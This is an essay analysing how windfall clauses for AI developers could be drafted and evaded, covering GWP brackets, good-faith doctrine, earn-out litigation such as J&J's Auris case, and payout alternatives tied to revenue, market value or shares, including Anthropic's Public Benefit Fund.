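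A company can also change its year-end, which usually creates one accounting period shorter than twelve months. Suppose the signatory reports two six-month periods with $1.5 trillion of profit in each. If the contract divides each profit by a full year's GWP, the signatory owes $70.8 billion twice, or $141.6 billion, instead of the $370.8 billion it would owe on the same profit reported as a single year. Auditors and regulators would not let it do this every year, but the savings from doing it once would cover the legal fees. The contract should scale GWP to the length of the period.

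The choice of exchange rate matters when the signatory does not report in dollars. A Japanese company's profit might be worth $3 trillion at the year's average rate but $2.7 trillion at the rate on the last day of the year. Using the last day's rate would save the company $60 billion. The contract should therefore convert profit at the same yearly rates that the World Bank uses for GDP.

O'Keefe and colleagues think drafters can remove enough of these ambiguities to make costly disputes unlikely, and that seems right. Drafters could name the exact series, the World Bank's GDP in current US dollars, and specify what replaces it if the World Bank stops publishing it. A competent lawyer could do this in an afternoon. But nobody might bother when the payout is decades away, and the signatory's lawyers might write the first draft.

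### Fixed and indexed thresholds

The drafters could avoid GWP by fixing the brackets in dollars, at $120 billion, $1.2 trillion and $12 trillion. O'Keefe and colleagues mention basing the payout on absolute profits, but object that this would not directly account for economic growth. The drafters could also set the brackets at their dollar value in the year of signing and raise them only with consumer prices. The table shows what a company with $3 trillion of profit would owe under each rule, in billions of dollars.

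| What happens after signing | Brackets follow GWP | Brackets fixed in dollars | Brackets follow prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices double and real output stays the same | 141.6 | 370.8 | 141.6 |
| Real output doubles and prices stay the same | 141.6 | 370.8 | 370.8 |

Fixed dollar brackets are simple and don't depend on anyone's statistics, but inflation slowly lowers their real value. At 3% a year, $1.2 trillion in 2060 would buy what about $360 billion bought in 2019, so the 20% rate would eventually reach companies that were nowhere near dominating the world economy. Few boards would sign a promise that became stricter every year only because of inflation.

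Brackets indexed to prices solve this, and they protect the distributor if AI makes the world much richer. They suit somebody who cares mainly about how much help the money can buy, but not somebody who worries about one company's power, because in a large enough economy several ordinary companies could owe the 20% rate. They also need a price index that still makes sense after AI has made some things nearly free and left others just as expensive.

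A compromise would be to keep GWP but use the figure from five years earlier. If world output doubled within five years, a company with $3 trillion of profit would still owe $370.8 billion at the end of that period, when many people AI had displaced would still be looking for work. If output then levelled off, the brackets would catch up over the next five years and the payout would fall to $141.6 billion. The older figure would also be available on time, with most of its revisions already made.

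The delay would make the promise more expensive in normal times. If profits were measured against GWP for 2021 rather than 2026, the company would owe about $412 billion instead of $359 billion. The drafters could offset this by setting the brackets about a quarter higher, so that the company would pay extra only if the world economy grew unusually fast.

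## Good faith, proof and what courts enforce

A contract can specify which GWP figure to use, but its drafters cannot list every way a company might shrink its measured profit over forty years. If the company finds one they missed, the distributor has to persuade a judge that the company broke its promise even though it followed the contract's wording. O'Keefe and colleagues hope that the duty to perform a contract in good faith will help. American courts read that duty into every contract, but they apply it sparingly.

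### Filling gaps in a contract

Delaware law governs many large American companies. In *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*, Justice LeGrow (2026), writing for the state's Supreme Court, explained that the duty of good faith is narrow. If a contract gives one side discretion over something central, and that side uses it to defeat the purpose of the deal, a court can require it to act reasonably. A court can also supply a missing term when something happens that neither side could have anticipated. But it will not add a protection the parties could easily have written in, even against an event that seemed unlikely when they signed.

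The duty of good faith would probably help most with accounting estimates. A windfall clause lets the signatory estimate how long its chips will last. If the company cut that estimate from five years to three in the first year its profits passed 1% of world output, and could give no other reason, a judge might well find that it had abused its discretion.

A spin-off would be harder to challenge. O'Keefe and colleagues published a list of possible evasions in 2020, and others have added to it since. The signatory's lawyers could show the judge that list to prove that the drafters could have anticipated the problem. Each published warning about a loophole therefore makes it a little harder to persuade a court to close that loophole, unless the drafters act on the warning.

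English judges are warier still. In 2022, according to John Bridge's *England & Wales & Windfalls*, they rarely implied a duty of good faith and had traditionally read even a written one as narrowly as they could. Some lower courts had begun to expect more from a company that expressly promised good faith, including honesty and loyalty to the agreed purpose. One court used such a promise to stop an early sale of property that would have cost the other party its commission, a case close to that of a signatory selling its AI just before the windfall. But the Court of Appeal had ruled on a written duty of good faith only once in the previous decade, and it confined the duty to two specific parts of the contract. Bridge notes that Canada's Supreme Court treats good faith as a general principle of contract law, so a British signatory and its distributor might do better to choose Canadian law.

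### A test borrowed from tax law

Tax authorities have the same problem, because no tax code can list every scheme. American tax law so includes a general test called economic substance, which Congress wrote into statute in 2010. A transaction passes only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position apart from the tax saved, and the taxpayer had a substantial purpose other than saving tax. A windfall clause could use the same test with "payout" in place of "tax", and add back to profit any amount that a transaction failing the test had removed.

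The test works well on some of the earlier examples. A company that cuts its prices by $1 trillion passes, because its shareholders are poorer. Moving $1 trillion of profit to another company with the same owners fails, because the owners have as much money as before. Research that costs $1 trillion and predictably returns $850 billion does change the owners' position, but it fails if the company did it only to lower the payout.

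It works less well on a spin-off, since the signatory could say, perhaps truthfully, that a separate company would find it easier to raise money or recruit staff. It also doesn't cover a change in the estimated life of a chip, because that isn't a transaction. A tax authority can also demand documents and impose penalties, while a distributor has only the powers the contract gives it.

### Knowing and intending

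No court has yet applied any of these ideas to a windfall clause. The closest contracts that courts have tested are earn-outs, which help a buyer and seller who disagree about what a business is worth. The buyer pays part of the price at once and promises more if the business reaches a target. The buyer then runs the business, so it has a lot of control over whether it will owe the rest. Charles River Associates' *Earnouts in M&A* (2026) reports that disputes are often about accounting choices and operating decisions, as disputes over a windfall clause surely would be.

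Qinetiq North America bought Cyveillance, a cyber technology company, for $40 million and promised up to $40 million more if revenue reached a certain level. The contract barred Qinetiq from diverting or deferring revenue "with the intent of reducing or limiting the Earn-Out Payment". Revenue fell short, and the sellers sued. They argued that the contract prohibited any decision that Qinetiq knew would put the payment at risk. In *Lazard Technology Partners, LLC v. Qinetiq North America Operations LLC* (2015), Chief Justice Strine rejected this reading. He held that Qinetiq breached the contract only if avoiding the payment was at least part of its motive, and that the sellers had not proved this.

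The sellers also relied on the implied duty of good faith. During negotiations, they had asked Qinetiq to promise that it would provide enough capital and staff to reach the target and would not divert contracts to other companies. Qinetiq had refused every request, and the court would not give the sellers protections they had failed to negotiate. A distributor could lose in the same way if it asked for a ban on dealings with sister companies but settled for a vague promise not to evade the payout.

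Under wording like Qinetiq's, a signatory could spend $1 trillion on research knowing that this would cut its payout by $200 billion, as long as it said it wanted the research.

### The surgical robots

Johnson & Johnson (J&J) made a much stronger promise in 2019, when it bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots. LeGrow sets out the terms. J&J paid $3.4 billion and promised up to $2.35 billion more if the robots met ten targets, eight of which were approvals from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). J&J had to pursue those approvals as hard as it usually did for its own "priority medical device products". It also promised not to act with the intention of avoiding an earn-out payment, and not to consider the cost of one in its decisions.

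J&J was already developing a rival robot called Verb. Within days of the takeover, it began a contest between Verb and Auris's main robot. The contest pulled more than 80 Auris staff away from the work needed for approval. Auris's robot won. J&J then merged the two projects, although it projected that this would cause a year's delay. When the chief executive asked why the combined project had a lower valuation than the two separate ones, the chief financial officer replied that the figure improved "when you consider what will also happen with [the] contingent payment". The robots met none of the ten targets.

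In 2024 a Delaware judge awarded the sellers more than $1 billion. The state's Supreme Court upheld most of the ruling in January 2026, because J&J had not made the effort it promised. The court also upheld a finding of fraud over a $100 million payment. J&J's chief executive had described that payment as highly certain, while the company did not disclose a patient's death that threatened the approval.

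But the Supreme Court reversed the part of the award that rested on the implied duty of good faith. The contract had tied the first approval to a particular FDA procedure, which the FDA then made unavailable. The trial judge had held that good faith required J&J to try the alternative. The Supreme Court said the sellers could have foreseen the change and had accepted the risk. *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud* (Weinstein, Richter and colleagues) attributes about $300 million of the original award to the implied duty. The final judgment was about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the sellers' law firm.

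The court enforced the written promises made to the sellers but would not imply others. A distributor could suffer a similar loss if its clause named an accounting rule that accountants later changed.

Fried Frank's *M&A/PE Quarterly, September 2024* (2024) reports that a day after the trial ruling against J&J, the same court found that Alexion had also failed to make the efforts it promised in an earn-out. The law firm Quinn Emanuel points out that such rulings are scarce because the parties often settle in private.

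### How much sellers receive

Sellers typically receive far less than the maximum earn-out. SRS Acquiom's *M&A Earnout and Milestone Trends* (2026) draws on 100 deals outside the life sciences that closed between 2021 and mid-2024. Buyers had paid something on 59% of the earn-outs in these deals, but only 21% of the maximum total. In the life sciences, sellers had received 19% of the money attached to milestones that had come due.

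People use earn-outs when they disagree about a company's prospects, and optimistic sellers are often just mistaken, so the unpaid remainder does not show that buyers cheated them. The 21% also counts only payments to date and may rise. The figures are more useful as a warning against treating the maximum as a forecast.

### Why a distributor would have a harder time

Auris's former shareholders had a personal claim to as much as $2.35 billion and a professional representative, Fortis Advisors, to pursue it. Auris's founder had taken a senior job in J&J's robotics division, where he could see how the company treated his robot. A distributor would have nobody inside the signatory. Its directors would lose no money of their own if they dropped a claim, and the intended beneficiaries might never find out.

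Earn-outs are also short. ABF Journal reports that no earn-out in a 2024 deal outside the life sciences ran for more than four years, and J&J's last deadline came less than six years after it signed. Under a windfall clause, forty years might pass before anyone had to argue about what the drafters meant. A single year's payout in the running example is also about 158 times the most that J&J could have owed.

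Even the successful sellers waited nearly seven years from the deal to the final judgment. J&J could still pay by then, but a signatory whose windfall was brief might not be able to. If the windfall lasted, the signatory might have become too powerful to sue.

J&J could neglect Auris's robot and still hope to profit from Verb, but a signatory that neglects its own profits hurts its shareholders more than it hurts the distributor. The distributor can therefore worry less about lazy managers and concentrate on profits that appear elsewhere.

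### What a court would award

If the signatory earns $3 trillion, reports it and refuses to pay, a court can work out the amount owed from the company's accounts. Will Greenman, commenting on Bridge's work, worried that a court might award only what the promise was worth when the company signed it. On the figures O'Keefe and colleagues use, that could mean $649 million instead of $488 billion a year. Greenman later agreed that the distributor should be able to recover its full loss in such a clear case.

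Bridge is much more worried about a breach that comes before the windfall, such as a secret sale of the AI. Of all the legal problems he considers, the lack of remedies concerns him most. He expects similar problems in other countries whose law derives from England's. He was a law student when he wrote this, and he recommends that an experienced barrister check it.

In English law, damages for breach of contract are meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept the contract. They cover only losses that both sides could have foreseen, when they signed, as a likely enough result of a breach. If the loss depends on something that might have happened, the judge scales the award by the chance that it would have happened, but awards nothing for a chance that is "remote speculation".

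If the signatory breached the clause by selling the AI with a 5% chance of a ten-year windfall, a judge who accepted that estimate would award the expected payout of $114 billion. A judge who put the chance at 1% would award $23 billion, and one who thought the idea was science fiction would award nothing. Judges are probably more willing to believe in such profits than they were in 2022, now that investors value an AI company at $1.5 trillion. The distributor would still have to prove its case from technical records that the signatory holds.

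A court can also order the signatory to do what it promised, a remedy called specific performance. English judges grant it only when damages would be inadequate, and they may well think damages adequate for a broken promise to pay money. A court could therefore refuse the order because damages are available, then refuse damages because the windfall was too remote. Asking for the order first might still help, because the judge may then value the loss at a later date, when the windfall is easier to see.

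A judge will also not order the signatory to break a contract with a buyer who acted in good faith, so the sale that breaks the promise can put the AI beyond the court's reach. Judges do disregard a sham company that owners set up only to escape their obligations, and insolvency law lets judges undo some fraudulent transfers, but an honest outside buyer can usually keep what it bought.

### When breaking the promise pays

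Weak remedies give the signatory a reason to break its promise. Suppose it owes D, has a probability p of losing in court, and spends L on lawyers. Keeping the promise costs D, while breaking it costs on average

pD + L

Breaking the promise is cheaper whenever p, the chance of losing in court, is below 1 − L/D. If D is $370.8 billion and L is $1 billion, keeping the promise saves the signatory money only if its chance of losing is above 99.7%. This calculation leaves out interest, angry employees and hostile governments, which could easily matter more to such a conspicuous company than its chances in court.

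Charging signatories more if they cheat could deter them. If the distributor expects to win half its cases, then each time it wins it needs to collect about twice what the signatory owed. But English courts won't enforce a penalty that is out of all proportion to the injured party's legitimate interest, and doubling a $370.8 billion debt would be open to that objection. Greenman suggests agreeing on damages in advance, which would spare the distributor from proving its loss if a court enforced the term.

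A signatory might want to lose a competition case, and so not defend itself very hard, because losing could release it permanently from its promise. British competition law voids any agreement that restricts competition, and Bridge thinks the regulator could, at a stretch, apply this to windfall clauses that a whole industry had adopted. The fine cannot exceed 10% of worldwide turnover, which for the company in the running example would be $500 billion, or about sixteen months of payouts. Bridge considers this scenario unlikely, and advises signatories not to urge their rivals to sign.

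### Repairs and their limits

Bridge also proposes ways to strengthen the remedies, though he doubts that any of them is foolproof. The contract could send disputes about the chance of a windfall to a panel of experts in AI, economics and law, whose decisions courts would rarely overturn. But the company would push for sceptics, and even good forecasters disagree widely about AI. A panel chosen at signing might be badly out of date decades later. The company would also know more about its own AI than the panel, and could break the promise when it saw that the panel was underestimating that AI.

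He suggests the contract could declare a windfall to be a realistic possibility, so the signatory could not call it remote speculation in court. He thinks judges would probably refuse to enforce this, because it could lead to huge damages over a windfall that might never have happened. A term that made specific performance the main remedy would probably fail as well, because English judges want to keep their discretion over such orders. He would still include both terms, because they might make a signatory hesitate.

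The distributor should also give something in return for the promise. English law will enforce a promise of a pure gift if the parties sign it as a deed, but a court won't order specific performance of it. What the distributor gives can be trivial, and an English court once accepted three chocolate wrappers. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that in the United States even a promise of a pure gift would bind the signatory, because courts there have traditionally favoured promises to charity. But the rule they quote also lets a court limit the remedy "as justice requires", and a signatory facing a bill of $370.8 billion would surely ask the court to do so.

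A bolder idea is to give the distributor part-ownership of the AI through a trust, so that its claim follows the AI to a buyer. The distributor would still have to prove which systems the trust covered. Promising unique shares instead of cash might also make a court more willing to order the company to keep its promise.

The argument against relying on English remedies seems strong where the signatory transfers its AI early. The J&J ruling suggests that American judges may be more willing to compensate for uncertain gains, since they upheld damages for approvals that the robot never received and might not have received even without the breach. But those judges had J&J's internal plans and projections as evidence, and a distributor would need similar evidence.

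### Terms and the evidence they need

The clause should begin by stating its purpose. English judges do not treat a statement of purpose as binding, but they consider it when they interpret the binding terms. "Sharing the benefits of AI" would be too vague, because a signatory could claim that almost anything it did shared them. The drafters could instead say that the owners must share extreme gains even if those gains appear in another company or form. Bridge would add a general duty of good faith and separate duties for particular situations, such as the sale of AI, so that a judge could not easily confine the duty to one part of the contract.

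For prohibitions, J&J's contract is a better model than Qinetiq's. The signatory should promise to ignore the payout when it chooses between prices, projects or accounting methods. The distributor would then need to show only that managers had considered the payout, not that they had intended to reduce it. Managers would learn to avoid mentioning the payout in emails. But a company can hardly plan a $3 trillion business without a spreadsheet that includes a $370.8 billion payout, and somebody will be tempted to compare the totals under different choices, which could provide the evidence the distributor needs.

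J&J's usual practice also provided a standard for judging its efforts. A windfall clause could likewise require the signatory to keep estimating asset lives and provisions as it did before it neared the first threshold, unless an independent accountant approved a change.

Each term needs its own kind of evidence:

| What the signatory does | Term that would catch it | What the distributor needs to see |
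|---|---|---|
| Writes off chips too quickly | Consistent accounting estimates | Asset lists and the dates when chips left service |
| Funds research mainly to cut the payout | Ban on counting the payout in decisions | Board forecasts and later results |
| Sells cheaply to a sister company | Ban on such deals unless that company joins the clause | Ownership records and contracts between the two |
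| Sells, licenses or spins off its AI | Notice before any transfer | Draft contracts and tests of unreleased models |
| Lets its owners use the AI privately | Charge at the price outsiders pay | Computing logs |

Notice matters because ownership of software can change hands instantly. English courts readily grant an injunction, an order that stops a breach before it happens, but the distributor has to learn of a planned breach in time to ask for one. Bridge gives the example of a day's notice before the signatory exchanges its intellectual property for another company's shares, which might be just enough time to reach a judge.

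Few developers would accept all these inspections from the day they signed, and not all of the inspections need to start then. A company with $1 billion of profit owes nothing however it writes off its chips, so the accounting checks could wait until profit reached perhaps $60 billion, half the first threshold. But developers have to give notice of transfers from the start, long before they have any profit to audit. The distributor would also have to keep what it learned confidential, since it would hear about mergers before investors did.

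Even with full access, the distributor might struggle to prove what managers were thinking. The contract could therefore list acts that count as a breach whatever the motive, such as transferring a model without notice or deleting computing logs. For other acts, it could apply the economic-substance test and make the signatory prove that it had a substantial purpose other than reducing the payout. A company that could not produce the forecast behind a $1 trillion research programme would have to add the programme's cost back to its profit.

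Expert panels are much better suited to settling these disputes than to predicting a windfall. Accountants may disagree about whether a chip will last three years or five, but they can check how long earlier chips lasted. They would have far less evidence for judging whether an unreleased model would one day earn $3 trillion.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the signatory should pay the distributor's legal fees and give it access to any AI that would be an advantage in court. Access could matter more than the fees if the signatory's best model is better at legal work than any alternative. To keep its case confidential and the model's advice reliable, the distributor would need to run the model where the signatory could not read the questions or alter the answers.

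## Tying the payout to revenue, market value or shares instead

The distributor would need much less of this evidence if the payout depended on something the signatory could not easily change. A clause could use the company's revenue or market value instead of its profit. It could also require the company to hand over shares instead of cash, or to pay only after an outside event such as a jump in unemployment. How well each option works depends on how easily the company can change the measure while its owners keep the gain.

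### The trade-off in catastrophe bonds

Insurers use catastrophe bonds to protect themselves against disasters too expensive to bear alone. Investors put money, say $200 million, into a safe account and collect interest from the insurer. If a hurricane meets the conditions in the contract, the insurer takes the money. Otherwise the investors get it back after a few years.

The contract has to specify which hurricanes trigger a payout. If it uses the insurer's own claims, the money arrives when the insurer needs it. But the insurer can then be careless about which houses it covers and generous in settling claims, since the investors are paying. If the contract uses the wind speed at named weather stations, the insurer can't influence the measure. However, a slow, wet storm might flood a city without strong winds, and the insurer would get nothing. Insurers call this mismatch between losses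 and payouts basis risk. Some contracts compromise by using the combined losses of all insurers in the region, which any one insurer can affect only slightly.

In a windfall clause, the company that can influence the measure is the one that pays, so it wants a low figure instead of a high one. The problem is otherwise much the same. Profit resembles the insurer's own claims because it is close to the gains the clause is supposed to share, but partly under the company's control. A measure the company can't influence will often be further from those gains.

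### Revenue

In the running example, a clause that took 7.4% of revenue would collect $370 billion from $5 trillion of sales, almost the same amount as the original clause. The company could not reduce this payout by writing off its chips faster, borrowing from its shareholders or overpaying its founder for patents. Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss in the first half of 2026 would not have reduced a revenue-based payout either, because the loss on its notes did not change its revenue.

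A signatory could still record sales later or sell cheaply to a sister company outside the clause. It could also have customers pay its suppliers directly. Suppose customers began renting computers from those suppliers for $1.5 trillion a year and paid the company only for the use of its models. The company's revenue would fall to $3.5 trillion and its costs to $500 billion. Its profit would still be $3 trillion, but the payout would be $111 billion lower. The company would not have to hide anything, and some customers might prefer the arrangement.

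Revenue is also a poor guide to whether a company has had a windfall. If competition cut the company's margin to 5%, it would earn $250 billion on $5 trillion of sales and owe $370 billion. A company that sold to everybody at cost would owe $148 billion and have no profit to pay it with. Even a very profitable company would drop some of its cheaper services. A service that costs 95 cents to provide and sells for a dollar earns five cents. At most of the rates the company is likely to face, a profit clause would take one of those cents. The revenue clause would take 7.4 cents, so the company would lose money on the service.

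Revenue probably works better as a floor. Suppose the signatory owed the larger of the amount under the original brackets and 2% of its revenue. On $5 trillion of revenue, the floor would be $100 billion. The company would normally pay $370.8 billion. It could lower that by reporting less profit, but reducing the profit below about $1.65 trillion would save it nothing more. Governments that find it hard to check companies' costs sometimes tax them this way. A company that reinvested everything would still owe the floor, although one with thin margins would need some protection from it.

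### Market value

O'Keefe and colleagues see a case for using market value, the share price multiplied by the number of shares. A company that spends all its would-be profit on research reports none, but its shares will rise if investors expect the research to succeed. Investors can also ignore an accounting loss they think is meaningless, as they did with Anthropic.

If the company in the running example were valued at twenty times its profit, it would be worth $60 trillion, and a yearly charge of 0.6% of market value would raise $360 billion. In practice the charge would raise less, because investors would pay less for the shares to account for the expected payouts. If they valued the company at twenty times its profit after the payout, its market value would fall to about $53.6 trillion and the payout to $321 billion.

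Managers could depress the share price by withholding good news, but that would be risky under securities law and would hurt any shareholder who wanted to sell. Giving shareholders something in exchange is an easier way to lower market value. A company that pays out $2 trillion in dividends is worth about $2 trillion less, and its shareholders have the cash. If shareholders instead swap $2 trillion of their shares for loans to the company, its market value also falls by $2 trillion. Either step would lower the yearly payout by $12 billion. The drafters could prevent this by basing the payout on enterprise value, which is the value of the company's shares plus its debts minus its cash. Neither the dividend nor the swap changes enterprise value.

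Enterprise value still falls if the company moves a business to a sister company. Moving $20 trillion of assets to a company with the same owners would reduce the payout by $120 billion a year, and the owners would lose nothing. So a clause based on market value needs the same rules about affiliates and successors as one based on profit. It also fails to capture private benefits of control, and may slightly reward them, because investors who expect a founder to take value for himself pay less for the shares, which lowers the payout.

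An unlisted company has no daily share price. Its value depends on what a few investors agree to pay in a funding round, and managers choose when to hold one. The drafters would also have to count claims that could turn into shares later. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the listing, before counting the extra shares the underwriters could buy. Part of that stake came from notes that converted into shares when the company went public. A measure that counted only shares would have missed those notes until the listing.

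Even a market price that no one has manipulated can be a bad measure of a windfall. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 in November 2026, and they closed at $88.91 on November 20. Across the whole company, that difference is worth more than $100 billion. If excited investors valued a signatory at $60 trillion for a year and then changed their minds, the distributor would have collected $360 billion for profits that never came. Averaging the price over several years would help with brief swings but not with a long bubble.

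O'Keefe and colleagues also point out that a payment could fall due in a year when the company has made no profit. At a rate of 0.6% with no threshold, Anthropic would have owed about $9 billion on its November valuation of $1.5 trillion, although its business had roughly broken even that year. Anthropic could have raised the money easily, since Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales that month. But a company whose shares collapsed between the valuation and the payment date might have to sell a large part of itself to pay. It could avoid that by paying in shares.

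### Giving shares instead of cash

A distributor that already owns shares does not need the company to calculate a windfall. If the company pays a dividend of $10 a share, the distributor gets $10 for each share it owns, like every other shareholder. The managers can't reduce that amount without also reducing what the other shareholders receive, and those shareholders can hire lawyers to contest the cut.

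The clearest weakness of a fixed stake is that it does not concentrate the payout on extreme profits. If shareholders received all of the company's $3 trillion profit, a 5% stake would bring in $150 billion, compared with $370.8 billion under the windfall clause. If the profit were $100 billion, the stake would bring in $5 billion and the clause nothing. Giving away shares also costs the company something on the day it does so, which makes a stake more expensive to promise than the clause.

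A warrant, which is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed in advance, comes closer to the original idea. Suppose a company has 18 billion shares worth $83 each and gives the distributor a warrant for 2 billion more at $830. The warrant pays nothing unless the share price rises more than tenfold. If the price reached $3,320, the company's existing shares would be worth about $60 trillion, and the distributor would gain $4.98 trillion by buying at $830, ignoring the effect of the new shares on the price. This is a windfall function based on the share price, so the distributor doesn't have to audit the company's depreciation charges.

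A warrant holder is easier to cheat than a shareholder because a warrant does not receive dividends. A company could pay out most of its value in dividends over the years and keep its share price below $830. It could also spin off its AI business to its shareholders, leaving the distributor with the right to buy shares only in what remained. Commercial warrants often lower the purchase price after a large dividend or give the holder a claim on the spun-off company. The drafters could copy those terms.

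The measures respond differently to the same company decisions. This table assumes that the company trades its shares at a fair price and that nobody has adjusted the terms:

| What the company does | Total market value | Price per share | Shares the distributor already owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells new shares for cash | Rises | Stays the same | Same value, smaller percentage |
| Buys back shares | Falls | Stays the same | Same value, larger percentage |
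| Pays a dividend | Falls | Falls | Worth less, but the distributor gets the dividend |
| Splits each share into two | Stays the same | Halves | Twice as many shares, same total value |
| Spins off a business to all its shareholders | Falls | Falls | Worth less, but the distributor gets shares in the new company |
| Sells a business cheaply to its founder | Falls | Falls | Worth less, with nothing in return |

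Issuing new shares can harm the distributor if the company sells them cheaply. Suppose the distributor owns 5% of a $60 trillion company and has no cash. The company offers every shareholder one new share for each old one, at almost no cost. Everybody except the distributor buys the new shares, so the distributor's stake falls to about 2.6%, and its value drops from $3 trillion to about $1.5 trillion. The distributor would lose very little if it could sell its right to buy the cheap shares, so a pledge of shares should guarantee that it can sell that right.

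A signatory could also create a new class of shares with a larger claim on profits. The rights attached to a share depend on its class, so the number of shares someone owns is a poor guide to what they are entitled to. Anthropic has five classes, and according to its registration statement only Class A and Class N have any claim on the company's profits. The founders' single Class F share has no such claim but carries 50.1% of the general vote. A promise of 5% of a company's shares should therefore specify 5% of everything the company's owners could receive through any class of share.

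### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic made the largest recent promise of this kind in October 2026, when it committed 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board can add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above "a set baseline". The fund might make large donations to charities or give money directly to particular groups. Anthropic's example is workers affected by AI, which is close to what O'Keefe and colleagues had in mind.

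Anthropic had put 846.84 million shares into the fund by November 20, according to the Japanese news report *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The report describes the baseline as the share price in the initial public offering, which Anthropic (2026) gives as $83. At that price the fund's shares were worth about $70 billion. *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (Associated Press, 2026) adds that the company expects about 20% of its shares to go to the public good. That figure includes earlier pledges from its founders, who have promised to donate 80% of their wealth, and from employees whose donations the company matches.

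The new shares Anthropic sold have already diluted the fund. A company worth $1.5 trillion at $83 a share has about 18 billion shares, and the fund's 846.84 million are roughly 4.7% of them. Anthropic probably calculated the 5% before it sold more than a billion new shares. The fund didn't lose any money, because the company received cash for the new shares, but it will get a slightly smaller part of any future windfall.

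The steps follow the company's value in Anthropic's announcement but its share price in the Japanese report, and the difference matters. If Anthropic sold $750 billion of new shares at $83, its total value would rise by 50%, but its share price would not move. A large dividend would lower both. A promise to add shares as the price rises should adjust the baseline for dividends, spin-offs and splits, or the company could delay the next step while its shareholders got richer.

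The phrase "every 50% increase" is ambiguous as well. It could mean that each step is half of the original value, so that the steps come at $2.25 trillion, $3 trillion, $3.75 trillion and so on. Or each step could be 50% above the last one, which puts the third at about $5.1 trillion. Starting from $1.5 trillion and a 5% stake, and ignoring dilution, the board could raise the fund's share of the company to these levels:

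| Value of the company | Steps of half the original value | Each step 50% above the last |
|---|---|---|
| $3 trillion | 9% | 7% |
| $15 trillion | 41% | 15% |
| $60 trillion | 161% | 23% |

The first reading could not apply indefinitely, because the fund would eventually own more than the whole company. The second reading seems more sensible, and it makes the promise generous. If the company in the running example had given away 23% of its shares, the recipients would be entitled to about $690 billion of a $3 trillion profit, nearly twice the payout under the windfall clause.

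But the board does not have to add any shares. If the company were worth $60 trillion, the fund would have $13.8 trillion with a 23% stake and $3 trillion with its original 5%, so the board decides whether the fund gets the other $10.8 trillion. A board that wanted to keep it could decline to add the shares, without having to manipulate the share price or move assets to another company.

The directors might well choose to be generous. Zinner explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and that its trustees appoint their own successors. Investors seeking a higher return could not easily replace this majority. But Mowshowitz concludes from the company's filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. They own a lot of Anthropic's stock, so they would bear part of the cost of each new step, although the founders have promised to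 donate most of their wealth.

A second weakness is that Anthropic owns the fund outright. Anthropic says it chose this structure so that it could switch between different kinds of giving. That may be useful, but the public benefits only when the fund gives away its shares or the money from selling them. Until then, a future board might look for a way to take the shares back. If Anthropic moved a business to its other shareholders, the fund's managers would also be in a weak position to object because they work for Anthropic, whereas an independent distributor with the same 846.84 million shares could sue.

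Anthropic barred the fund from using its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving in any country. That partly answers the worry that a company could use its payout to buy influence, though funding a popular cause can gain a company political allies without any lobbying.

Experts interviewed for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) thought the company had left itself wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. At today's value, each 2% of the company is worth about $30 billion, and Anthropic has already given away more than twice that. If the company were worth $60 trillion, each 2% would be worth $1.2 trillion.

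### The OpenAI Foundation's extra shares

The OpenAI Foundation is in a stronger position in one respect, because it is a separate nonprofit that already owned about 26% of OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring. Taylor announced that it would also receive extra shares if OpenAI reached a far higher valuation, which works much like a warrant.

A single milestone can bring back the sudden jump in the payout that O'Keefe and colleagues designed their brackets to avoid. Suppose, for illustration, that the Foundation owned 26% of the company and would get another 5% when the company's value reached $5 trillion. Just below that value, the other owners' 74% would be worth $3.7 trillion. Just above it, they would own 69%, worth $3.45 trillion. Their stake would not be worth $3.7 trillion again until the company's value reached about $5.36 trillion. To avoid the loss, they could ask for a large dividend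 to keep the company below $5 trillion, or delay the funding round that would put a price on it.

Anthropic's smaller steps give shareholders much less reason to do this. At each step, the other shareholders give up about 2% of the company, but they recover that loss if its value rises by roughly another 2%. A warrant with a fixed purchase price would be smoother still, because each extra dollar on the share price adds the same amount to the warrant's value.

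The Foundation would also need to know what counts as a valuation. Investors in private companies sometimes accept a high price per share in return for extra protection if the company later fails, so the headline price can overstate what ordinary shares are worth. If the Foundation were due shares when the valuation reached a milestone, an overstated price would give it those shares early. The company could also lower its valuation by selling a few shares cheaply to a friendly buyer, but the buyer would gain at the other owners' expense. Faking a low valuation would therefore cost the owners more than assuming a short life for chips in the company's accounts.

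### An event outside the company

A clause could tie the payout to the wider economy instead of the company's accounts or share price. It might require a payout if unemployment passed 20% in a set number of countries, or if wages fell below a certain share of world income. No single company could easily change those figures. They are also much more direct measures of the harm that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped the money would relieve.

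The basis risk of a payout triggered by job losses would be enormous. The signatory could owe hundreds of billions of dollars without having earned a windfall if a rival's AI put people out of work, but would owe nothing if it earned $3 trillion while most people kept their jobs. Few boards would agree to pay for a competitor's success. An event trigger is probably more useful for deciding when the distributor can spend money or sell shares that it already holds.

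Basing the payout on the whole industry's profit may be a better compromise. Some catastrophe bonds also use an industry total. Suppose ten AI companies sign, earn $300 billion each and apply the original brackets to their combined profit. Together they owe $370.8 billion, or about $37 billion each if they split it equally. Under separate clauses, each would owe only $1.8 billion. If one company hides $100 billion of profit, the total payout falls by $20 billion, but the company's own share falls by $2 billion, so it saves two cents for each dollar it hides instead of twenty.

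The same arrangement makes each company pay for profits it did not earn. A signatory whose products failed would still owe its tenth of the payout unless the contract tied its portion to its own results, which would again give it a reason to hide them. Competition authorities might also object to ten rivals pooling part of their profits. The total would exclude the profits of any important company that refused to sign.

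### How OpenAI and Microsoft gave up on a test for AGI

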